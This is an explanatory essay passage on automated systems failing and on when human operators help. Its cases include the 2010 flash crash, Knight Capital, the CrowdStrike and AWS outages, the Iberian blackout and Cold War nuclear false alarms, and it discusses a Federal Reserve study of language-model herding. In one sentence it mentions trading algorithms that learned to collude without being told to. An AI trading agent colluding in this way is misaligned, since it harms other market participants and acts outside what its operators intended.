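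At 2:32 pm, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its portfolio against a falling market. The E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The company's staff had set the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours.

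Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They soon began selling too. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the combined selling pushed the futures down about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

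The programs then began passing the same contracts among themselves. In about 15 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. That share implies that the whole market was trading roughly 3,700 contracts a second. The exchange's head, Duffy (2010), told the Senate that about 1.6 million contracts changed hands from 2 to 3 pm Eastern time, so this was about eight times the hour's average pace.

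The selling program's rule worked badly in these conditions. High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but much of this volume came from the programs trading the same contracts back and forth. The more they traded with each other, the faster the rule made the selling program sell. Meanwhile, offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, objected that the order was only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while it was being carried out. Both figures can be right and the order still be to blame, because a program that aims for 9% of volume will end up near 9% however much damage it does. CME's stronger argument is that market sentiment was already bad before the order arrived. IFM (2011) notes that sell orders in the futures already far outnumbered buy orders between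 2:30 and 2:45. The order probably would not have had the same effect in a calmer market.

### Five seconds without trading

At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. CME's "stop logic" pauses trading when the next trades would set off a chain of stop-loss orders and push the price beyond a preset range. Stop-loss orders are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a given level. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but nothing trades. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

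Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what is happening, but it is a long time for a computer, and the pause let buy orders build up while the price stood still. One event isn't enough to prove that the pause caused the recovery, since the contracts were cheap by then and buyers might have come back anyway. But the timing is hard to attribute to chance, and no other safeguard had worked by that point.

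The pause covered only the futures. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved sharply, so that staff could check the data and how much risk the firm had taken on. The firms' pauses protected them individually but together took buyers out of a market that was still open. Some sell orders then met "stub quotes", placeholder offers as low as a penny that nobody expected to trade at. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

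CME's automatic pause helped its market because it stopped buyers and sellers together, so nobody could trade at an absurd price during the pause. The firms' automatic pauses hurt the other market because they removed buyers while sellers kept trading, which is another example of the regulator's dilemma.

That evening, people at the exchanges and at FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel the trades that were at least 60% off. The cancellations, which no program had the authority to make, undid a good deal of harm. But the cutoff was arbitrary. Someone who had sold shares at a 55% discount did not get them back, and FOW reports that many trades at depressed prices stood.

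### Choosing when to halt

The pause worked because people had picked a good rule in advance, which they don't always do. After the crash of 1987, American exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which halt the whole stock market after a large fall. In 2010 the first of them required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index and did not apply after 2:30 pm, but the big order started at 2:32.

Regulators later lowered the first threshold to 7%, measured on the S&P 500, and added limits for individual shares. The 7% breaker halted trading for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the market reopened in an orderly way each time. China's new breaker fared much worse in January 2016. It paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. Because the thresholds were so close, investors had a strong reason to sell before trading stopped. The breaker closed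 the market on two of its first four days, and the regulator then suspended it.

Circuit breakers loosen tight coupling by halting trading, as the gaps between aircraft do in air traffic control. How long a halt should last depends on whether programs or people need the time. A five-second halt gives programs time to enter new orders, while a 15-minute halt gives people time to read the news and call each other.

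### Knight Capital

The broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares in 2012. On 1 August its software malfunctioned, and its staff had no automatic safeguard to help them stop it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault dated from 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but didn't delete it from its router, the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In 2005 engineers moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and nobody tested the function afterwards. In July 2012 they wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched it on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code, and Knight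 didn't require a second person to check the work.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, orders that reached the eighth server activated the old function, which kept sending more orders because it received no signal to stop.

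Senior staff noticed the problem almost at once. Shares were accumulating in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen gave no alarm and didn't show the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, and staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

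The engineers looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This spread the fault from the eighth server to the other seven, because incoming orders still carried the reused flag, which started Power Peg on the old version. Going back to the old version is usually a sensible first move, and it is how most airlines fixed the A320.

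In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion that it didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million. Knight merged with another trading firm the following year.

People failed both before and after trading opened at 9:30. The technician who missed a server and the colleagues who ignored the emails had plenty of time. A second technician could probably have prevented the failure, and the SEC thought so too. After 9:30, people watching a slow screen had to diagnose a fault that was making over a thousand trades a second, and their best guess made it worse. Bainbridge recommended an automatic response to failures this fast. Knight already had certain trading strategies that shut down automatically when their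 losses passed a limit, but the router had no similar safeguard.

A federal rule in force since July 2011 required brokers to have automatic controls of this kind. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's systems and concluded that the firm met the rule, but they had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what SEC (2013) describes as the agency's first case under the rule.

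Knight bore most of the damage. Its trades distorted prices, and 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them. Some outsiders got worse prices than they should have, and others got better ones. But the other brokers ran different software and kept operating. If several large brokers had bought the same router from one supplier, they could all have been running the same untested function.

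### Whether people herd more than machines

Human traders also crash markets. On 19 October 1987, long before high-frequency trading, the Dow fell 22.6%, its largest one-day percentage loss. People often cite this crash as proof that human panic is the deeper problem.

Formulas drove some of the selling in the 1987 crash, so it isn't a clean example of human trading. Many large funds used "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling index futures as prices fell in order to limit losses. It protects one fund well, but when many funds follow it, their sales lower the price, which triggers more selling by all of them. Share prices also collapsed in countries where hardly anyone used portfolio insurance, so ordinary fear must have caused much of the fall. The crash is therefore evidence against both human and formula-driven trading. It also shows that a human operator adds little if the job is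 to carry out a formula's instructions.

Laboratory experiments can separate the two more cleanly. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, uses language models to repeat an experiment that other economists had run on 32 financial professionals. Each trader gets a private, imperfect clue about whether an asset is worth a lot or a little, and sees what earlier traders did. A trader who ignores the clue to follow the others is herding.

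The researchers tested four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, all since superseded, and averaged the results. Depending on the version of the game, the models acted on their own information in 61 to 97% of decisions, compared with 46 to 51% for the professionals. The models ignored their own information because of what others had done in 0 to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people. When the models did this, they usually traded against the crowd.

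This is decent evidence that a language model is less likely to follow a crowd than a professional trader is. The models even made too little use of other people's trades, which contain useful information. When the researchers gave them guidance on maximising profit, the models used earlier trades more where that was profitable, though they still tended not to herd. A financial firm would probably give such guidance, so the models that firms use may herd more than the models did in the first set of results.

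In another, more worrying variation, red meant that the asset was probably valuable and green that it probably wasn't, and the models made very few rational decisions. This might briefly confuse any trader, but everyone who relied on the same model would make the same mistake at the same time.

The experiment also gives each trader a separate clue, so it leaves out the main danger of shared models. If 100 traders all get their judgement from one model, its mistakes will make them all wrong together. This is not herding as the experiment defines it, because each trader followed their own information. Hansen and Lee say they did not study this problem, which they call model monoculture. They also mention work by other researchers in which trading algorithms learned to collude without anyone telling them to.

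The paper's introduction lists the 2010 flash crash, along with the Dutch tulip mania, as an example of human irrationality. The flash crash seems a poor example, because programs did so much of the trading.

### What regulators say about shared models

Financial regulators worry more about shared models than about the kind of herding studied in laboratory experiments. In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that generative AI could lead to herding and concentrated risk, and so amplify market swings (Treasury & Risk, *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets*, 2025). He was partly concerned that firms would give their AI agents much the same goal.

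The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee made the argument in more detail that April. If many banks use models with the same weakness, they could all misjudge the same risk and misprice loans in the same direction. Trading firms with similar models could build up similar positions and then all sell during a crisis. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, had raised the point about correlated trading in 2024. Its October 2025 report on how to monitor firms' use of AI focused on their dependence on a few suppliers and on how little data authorities have about it.

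These warnings rest more on reasoning and older crashes than on measurements of AI models in markets. The reasoning is good because it follows the two-bank example, with a model in place of the portfolio, but we lack data on the correlation. Regulators can see how much capital a bank has, but often can't see which model its traders consult.

A rule that a person must approve each trade would not fill the gap. Hansen and Lee (2026) presented *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* at a Bank of Finland and European Systemic Risk Board conference in June and described futures ranging from people using AI for advice to fully autonomous trading. The two may differ less in systemic safety than they seem to. If a thousand fund managers each read and approve the same model's advice, they may add very little independent judgement.

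Beale's remedy would apply here fairly directly. A firm whose models gave the same answers as everyone else's would have to hold more capital, and a firm that paid for a different model would hold less. The supervisor could run a common set of test cases through each firm's systems and compare the answers, without seeing the models. Comparing answers matters because models from different suppliers may still make the same mistakes, so counting suppliers could be misleading. The drawback, as the table shows, is that some firms would end up using a model that is slightly worse on its own.

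## Software outages, a power blackout and recovery by hand

Many repairs are harder than reloading the A320's old software. In three large failures in 2024 and 2025, people had very little time to stop the damage from spreading, and then took between 14 hours and 11 days to undo most of it. These failures are a good test of whether people add resilience mainly by repairing a system after it fails.

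### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon, which companies install on their computers to detect attacks. Attackers change their methods quickly, so CrowdStrike often sends Falcon small files that describe what to look for. It released a faulty one for Windows at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimates that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then.

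CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the 21 fields in files of this type and the 20 values that Falcon supplied to compare with them. Earlier files allowed any value in the 21st field, so Falcon never needed the missing value. The new file required a specific value there, and Falcon read past the end of its list into memory it wasn't supposed to use. CrowdStrike's checking program had approved the file because it was written on the assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 values.

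In most software, an invalid memory read would crash only one program. But Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where the same error stops the whole machine.

Many machines crashed at once because Falcon downloaded these files automatically. Some cautious customers had chosen to run an older version of Falcon, but that setting didn't cover the small files. Machines that were switched off during the 78 minutes didn't crash, and neither did those running Linux or macOS, which, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, didn't use the file. The crashed machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included many at airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. Each customer had made its own computers safer from attackers, but because they all used the same software, one fault could crash many of them at once, much as banks that all buy the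 same mix of assets can fail together.

CrowdStrike had corrected the file within 78 minutes, but most of the crashed machines couldn't download the correction because each time they restarted, they loaded the bad file and crashed again, usually before they could connect to the internet. Someone had to start each machine in a restricted mode, delete the file and restart it. For office computers, a technician generally had to visit the machine or talk an employee through the steps by phone. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed that machine's 48-digit recovery key, and some administrators had stored the keys on servers that had crashed too.

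If each repair took 15 minutes, fixing 8.5 million machines would take about 2.1 million hours, or a 40-hour week for 53,000 technicians. Some machines needed less attention because they downloaded the correction after enough restarts. Others belonged to companies with too few technicians. Delta Air Lines' chief executive said that its staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, and the airline cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

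CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of its Windows machines were online by the evening of 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July, which is within normal weekly variation. These percentages make the repair look a little faster than it was, because they include machines that never crashed. If a third of the machines had crashed, 3% of the total being offline would mean 9% of the crashed ones were still down after nearly six days.

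### Staged rollout

A much cheaper remedy is a staged rollout, which sends an update to a few machines first. A company might release a file to 1% of its customers' machines, wait an hour, and continue only if those machines are still running. On 19 July this would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. A program can watch for crashes and stop the release, so nobody has to be alert at the right moment. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged rollout for these files and given customers more control over when they receive them.

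Staged rollout reduces correlated failure without requiring customers to buy different software. For a security product, however, it means that 99% of customers would wait longer for protection from a new attack. An hour's wait seems well worth it to help avoid another outage that lasts days.

Staged rollout only catches faults that show up quickly. Knight Capital installed its new trading code in stages over several days in July 2012, but the code wasn't used until 1 August, so the company learned nothing from the staging. A small trial can also miss faults that are rarely triggered. Suppose that 6,000 A320s with the faulty software would together have one sudden dive a month. A trial group of 60 aircraft would then average one every eight years, and no airline would wait that long for an update meant to improve safety.

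### The empty address record at Amazon

Late on 19 October 2025, a fault at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, began to disrupt thousands of websites and apps. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* lists Signal and Snapchat among them. The fault was in Northern Virginia, the largest of AWS's data centre regions. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the outage in detail, using Pacific time.

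DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, which translates its name into the numerical addresses of its machines. These machines change constantly, so AWS updates their DNS records automatically. A program called the Planner writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans from separate locations, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

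At 11:48 pm two of the Enactors interfered with each other:

1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusually long delays while applying it.
2. Enactor B meanwhile applied a much newer plan and began deleting plans that were many generations old.
3. Enactor A, whose check was now out of date, overwrote the newer plan for DynamoDB's main address with its old one.
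4. Enactor B deleted that old plan, which was now in use, and so removed every address from the record.

Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which process acts first. Programs that looked up DynamoDB's address in that region now found none and couldn't open new connections.

The automation couldn't repair the record because deleting the plan in use had left the system in an inconsistent state in which none of the three Enactors could apply another plan. Running more than one Enactor had also made the fault possible, because it took two working at once to empty the record. As at the Fermi reactor, a safety feature had created a new way to fail, although a single Enactor would have been more vulnerable to ordinary breakdowns.

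Engineers identified the problem after 50 minutes. They then had to get some of their internal tools working again with temporary fixes before they could continue. They restored the addresses by 2:25 am, two hours and 37 minutes after the record emptied.

The outage as a whole lasted another 12 hours, because other systems had failed in the meantime. Computers that customers were already renting kept running, but AWS had trouble starting new ones. To start one, its management software needs a current "lease" on the physical server, and it uses DynamoDB to keep the leases up to date. Many leases had expired by the time DynamoDB came back, and the software tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue.

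AWS had no established procedure for this, so its engineers carefully tried several fixes. At 4:14 am they limited the incoming work and began restarting selected management machines, which cleared the queues. The software had renewed all the leases by 5:28 am.

Then an automatic health check made the outage worse. It tested new computers before their network settings had arrived, marked working equipment as faulty, and repeatedly took it out of service and put it back. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 am by turning off the automatic removal of equipment. Most services were normal by 2:20 pm, though some customers' Redshift databases weren't available until the following morning.

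AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also planned to limit how much capacity the health check could remove, and to test the lease recovery regularly. The limit works somewhat like staged rollout, because both restrict the damage an automatic system's mistake can do before someone notices.

The summary explains much of the delay in recovery, since most of it came from one recovering system overloading the next. The Pragmatic Engineer still complains that the summary overlooks why recovery took so long, and mentions a claim by the news site The Register that AWS had lost staff who knew the systems well. The summary doesn't show whether more experienced engineers would have been faster, but the claim is plausible for the hours spent on the leases, because staff without a written procedure must rely on what they know.

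### The oscillations before the Iberian blackout

At 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, leaving about 55 million people without electricity. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, set up a 49-member panel from grid operators and regulators, led by experts from two unaffected operators. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found a combination of causes, and human operators contributed to one of them.

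Half an hour before the collapse, power and voltage began to swing back and forth across the grid, first from 12:03 to 12:08 and again from 12:19 to 12:22. Swings like these can damage a grid if they grow, so operators in Spain and France followed an agreed protocol to damp them. The swings subsided after the operators reduced Spain's exports to France, reconnected power lines inside Spain and changed the settings of a direct-current link between the countries.

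But the same actions raised the voltage. In an alternating-current grid, some power flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Engineers call this reactive power, and a surplus of it pushes the voltage up. Heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power, but as their load falls they absorb less and can even produce it. Cutting exports reduced the load on the lines, and reconnecting ten more lines (Bialek, 2026, *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*) spread the remaining load more thinly. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the swings.

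It would be harsh to call this an operator error, because the voltage was still within its permitted range afterwards and a computer following the same protocol would have had the same effect.

EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) is more critical. The American research institute counted more than 100 manual switching actions that morning that affected the voltage. Control-room software often recalculates the state of a grid only every five or ten minutes, so operators who switch equipment quickly can make further changes before the software has accounted for the earlier ones. EPRI also asks why nobody started hydroelectric plants to damp the swings, as operators of other grids often do. The review was paid for by Iberdrola and Endesa, power companies with an interest in how blame is divided between generators and the grid operator, but the question about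 hydroelectric plants is still a good one.

### A collapse in 84 seconds

At 12:32 the swings had stopped and the voltage was still below 420 kilovolts, the upper limit in most of Europe. The voltage then rose quickly. The times below come from the panel's report and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise in many places |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 megawatts of generation |
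| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 megawatts) |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces begin to disconnect (928 megawatts) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link, the last connection to France, disconnects |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power and left the lines carrying less power. Both effects raised the voltage further, which made the next plant disconnect. Plants disconnect automatically to protect their own equipment, but together these disconnections brought down the grid, much as trading firms' separate pauses took buyers out of the market in 2010. Some plants disconnected earlier than the rules allowed because their owners had set the voltage threshold too low.

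Connecting more shunt reactors would have helped, but Spanish operators switch them by hand and didn't have time. Only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and even someone who noticed the voltage rise immediately had 57 seconds before the Granada transformer disconnected. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) places the first excessive voltages at collector substations, which gather the output of several plants. The grid operators could not observe these substations.

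The panel recommends switching the reactors automatically, in line with Bainbridge's advice for failures that take seconds. But an automatic defence only works against the kind of failure it is designed for. Spain and Portugal already had a system that cuts off customers when generation falls short. It worked as designed on 28 April but couldn't stop the collapse. According to Bialek, cutting off customers even tended to push the voltage higher.

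Other automatic defences worked well. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) notes that protective devices kept the disturbance from spreading further into Europe. Four Spanish nuclear reactors running at full power shut down automatically when the grid's frequency dropped, according to the Spanish nuclear regulator CSN (2026). Nuclear plants still need electricity after a shutdown, and their diesel generators are designed to start automatically when the outside supply fails.

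### Restarting the grid

Restarting a dead grid is called a black start. Most power stations need electricity to start, so operators begin with a few that can start without it, usually hydroelectric ones. Each of these stations supplies a small "island" of customers, and the operators have to keep supply and demand balanced while they enlarge the islands and join them together.

They also had help from abroad. Modern Power Systems reports that a line from France was live again at 12:44, 11 minutes after the collapse, and the link to Morocco at 13:04. By 15:30 eight electrical islands were running in Spain, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). ENTSO-E (2025) recorded that Portugal's two black-start stations failed at first and succeeded at 16:11 and 17:26. The Portuguese transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and the Spanish one at about 04:00. Red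 Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says it had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00.

The recovery was fast for a country of Spain's size, but parts of the plan failed. Black starts didn't work in Galicia, Cantabria, Andalusia and several other areas, which had to wait for power from their neighbours. Phones failed at local distribution companies and power stations, although the transmission operators' systems kept working. Solar plants that nobody could control made some separately powered sections of the grid unstable.

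Spain's competition regulator, the CNMC, examined the restoration in a report dated 30 September 2026. González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, writes that the CNMC called it "swift and effective" but found that nobody had tested the whole process. Some stations in the plan were unavailable on the day, so operators had to use others. This is decent evidence for keeping people in charge of a restart, since they worked around a plan that was partly wrong. It also suggests that the operators were lucky to have working grids next door, because if the collapse had spread across Europe, the areas with failed black starts would have waited much longer.

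### When people help a recovery

| | Time for people to stop the damage | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Almost none once a machine had the file; 78 minutes until the company withdrew it | Nearly 6 days until 97% of Windows machines were online, nearly 11 until about 99% were |
| Amazon | None before the record emptied | 2 hours 37 minutes for the address record, 14½ hours for most services |
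| Iberian grid | About half an hour of warning signs, then 84 seconds | 12 hours for Portugal's transmission grid, 15½ for Spain's |

In all three cases people were too slow to stop the failure once it was spreading, but they did most of the recovery work. This fits the view that people are more useful the more time they have. But people look better in these cases than they would in a random sample of failures, because when automation repairs itself, customers may not notice and nobody writes a long report. AWS says it designed its address system to recover by itself from a wide variety of problems, but there is no count of how often it did.

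People were also needed partly because nobody had automated the repair. Microsoft has since added a feature to Windows that lets a computer download a fix from the internet when it can't start. If it works as intended, a future fault like CrowdStrike's would need far fewer technicians. Engineers can automate the repair of any failure they have seen before. The case for human repairers is stronger when the failure is new, like the expired leases at AWS or Europe's first grid collapse caused by high voltage.

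The number of people needed to repair a system depends on whether they can fix the fault centrally or must fix each machine. AWS's engineers could correct one address record for everyone, but CrowdStrike's customers had to repair machines one by one, so the work grew with the number of crashes. When many companies' computers fail on the same morning, the companies can't easily borrow technicians from one another. Technicians who normally repair machines remotely are also much less useful when the machines can't connect to the network, because someone then needs physical access to them.

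Repairers also need tools that still work during the failure. AWS's engineers had to fix their own tools first, some companies couldn't access their recovery keys, Spanish power stations lost phone service, and Waymo's buildings lost power in the San Francisco blackout. The panel on the Iberian blackout wants grid operators and important power stations to have at least 24 hours of communications that don't rely on public networks. The equipment would be expensive and might sit idle for 20 years, but it would cost much less than a longer blackout.

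Practice is harder to get because reliable systems rarely fail, as Bainbridge pointed out. The panel proposes making realistic black-start tests mandatory every three years, with joint training for grid operators and power companies at least as often. Testing a single station is still easier than restarting Spain's whole grid, which no one will shut down for practice. But a test would reveal, before a real blackout, whether the station can start.

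## False alarms in nuclear warning and missile defence

Nobody can call back a ballistic missile, so people who watch for a nuclear attack have to recognise a false alarm before anyone acts on it. They have little time. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine can arrive much sooner.

People have caught every known false alarm of a nuclear attack. Air defence crews have a worse record, having shot down aircraft from their own side and a passenger airliner.

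### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported a missile launch from the United States, and soon afterwards four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for the Oko early-warning satellites, and had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real.

The "launches" were probably sunlight reflected from clouds. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the sun, the American missile base at Malmstrom in Montana and the satellite Cosmos 1382 were in line at that moment. High clouds over the base could have reflected enough sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor to resemble a missile's hot exhaust. Each new "launch" would then have been another cloud reflecting sunlight. If so, the five warnings had a common cause, so the fifth added hardly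 any evidence of an attack to the first.

Petrov's staff checked the equipment and software and found no fault. According to the British think tank Chatham House, readings from other satellites agreed with the warning, and the computer gave it the highest reliability rating. Petrov distrusted this rating because he thought the system couldn't technically reach it in those conditions. Operators could also look at the satellite's picture. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that it did not confirm a launch, but Chatham House writes that poor weather ruled out a visual check.

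Petrov's best reasons for doubt came from outside the satellite system. He believed that the United States would start a nuclear war with a massive attack rather than five missiles, and that a sudden attack was unlikely even in a tense year. He also knew that the system was new and gave false alarms. He was an engineer by training and had spent several weeks debugging its main computer. He reported a false alarm, although he later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50.

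Petrov's case is close to ideal for a human checker, because a reflection off a cloud could have corrupted little of what he relied on. A programmer could have written a rule that five missiles are too few for a first strike, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand. Some luck was also involved, since Petrov was covering for a sick colleague who might have judged differently.

### How much depended on Petrov

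In the popular version of the story, Petrov saved the world. Chatham House comes close to this, writing that the alarm could very easily have led to nuclear war. But for that to happen, several other things would have had to go wrong:

1. The command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff would have had to believe the alarm.
2. The country's leaders would have had to agree to send a "preliminary command", which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order but doesn't launch anything.
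3. The General Staff would have had to receive confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
4. The leaders would then have had to order a launch.

The third step was the biggest obstacle because it required nuclear explosions, which sunlight can't cause. Soviet planners had considered and rejected launching as soon as the sensors reported an attack. Podvig concludes that the danger of the 1983 alarm is "somewhat exaggerated". He also thinks that the computer's warning went automatically to the General Staff. If so, Petrov's report informed his superiors' judgement but didn't determine whether they received the warning.

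In a post, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), which Podvig runs, still praises Petrov's decision and admits that nobody knows what would have happened if he had confirmed the attack. That seems right. Podvig's account of the command chain is more convincing than the popular story, and even Chatham House accepts that the Soviet Union probably did not plan to launch on warning alone. But hardly any documents are available, and his account rests largely on memoirs and interviews. A preliminary command could also have been dangerous in itself if the Americans had noticed it and raised their own alert.

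The Soviet Union could wait because it expected enough missiles to survive an attack. One document that Podvig cites assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. This gave the chain of command the slack that Perrow found missing in tightly coupled systems. Petrov's judgement mattered, but probably less than the decision to wait for explosions.

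### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

The United States used two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars track the missile itself. A cloud that causes an error in a satellite is unlikely to cause one in a radar, so their errors should be only weakly correlated.

On 9 November 1979, someone accidentally fed a simulated attack into the live computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warns of missile attacks. The screens showed a massive raid. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, says that a separate $16 million facility for testing software should prevent a repeat.

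The Soviet Union had made almost the same mistake. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran its computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. According to Podvig, the resulting alarm about a Chinese attack reached every higher command centre. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

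A faulty chip caused the American false alarms of June 1980, which Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. At about 2:26 am on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later the Pentagon's display also showed submarine-launched missiles.

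The officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the sequence of launches made no sense, and the attack data differed between command posts. The satellites and one type of radar sent their data directly to all the command posts, so staff could compare these data with NORAD's transmissions. If NORAD had been their only source, staff would have found the false messages much harder to dismiss.

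The chip was in equipment that prepared NORAD's messages for transmission. To check that the lines were open, NORAD continually sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's staff couldn't see this, because they had no display of what they were sending. Three days later the staff ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the bomber crews had to start their engines again.

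People also carried out some of the wrong responses. The controller at Strategic Air Command was following an instruction to alert the crews at any indication of an attack. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. The Air Force later told the controller that, under most conditions, NORAD's data should first be compared with the sensors.

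Hart and Goldwater conclude that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war, while GAO writes that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis". Both could be true, since a Soviet observer might have reacted to the bombers even if no one in Washington planned to use them.

The senators also worried about the opposite mistake, that officers might not believe a real attack if it began with a few minutes of nonsense on the screens. Staff were used to dismissing warnings. From January 1979 to June 1980 they held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, or nearly two a week, in addition to 3,703 routine ones. Four cases went to more senior officers, and none reached the final stage, which would have included the president.

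Soviet operators were used to false alarms too, and Podvig thinks their low opinion of the equipment helped them to recognise errors. This is a version of Bainbridge's irony, because operators would find it harder to disbelieve a false alarm from a system that had been right for twenty years. Engineers should still reduce false alarms, and GAO found in 1985 that NORAD continued to have them.

### What near misses can prove

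These cases are weaker evidence for human judgement than they seem. A false alarm that started a nuclear war would have destroyed much of the evidence and killed many of the people who might have studied it, so the surviving records would contain only alarms that ended well, whether people were good at catching them or just lucky.

There have also been few serious false alarms. Suppose people had faced five and stopped all of them. Even with a 45% chance of failing each time, they would have had about a 5% chance of a perfect record. A clean record over five alarms therefore can't rule out an unacceptably high failure rate.

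We also don't know what a fully automated system would have done. No country is known to have connected its sensors directly to its missiles, and alarms that software correctly filtered out are less likely to appear in memoirs. Podvig thinks the most serious Soviet incidents are known, but he calls the record "fragmentary and incomplete".

The nuclear cases are more useful for learning how people caught the errors than for judging how often people fail to catch them. In 1979 and 1980, people had sensors that didn't share the fault, and Petrov had his own understanding of the warning system and of how a war might begin. Air defence gives a better idea of the failure rate because its record includes the disasters.

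### Shooting down the wrong aircraft

On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. Patriot is a ground-based system that fires at aircraft and incoming missiles. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes three safeguards that failed. The computer misidentified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft didn't work properly, a problem the army had seen in many exercises. The operator, who had to approve firing, accepted the computer's identification.

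The operator was a poor safeguard because their approval depended heavily on the machine's output. An army investigation criticised the Patriot units for "trusting the system without question", a habit of automation bias across a whole organisation.

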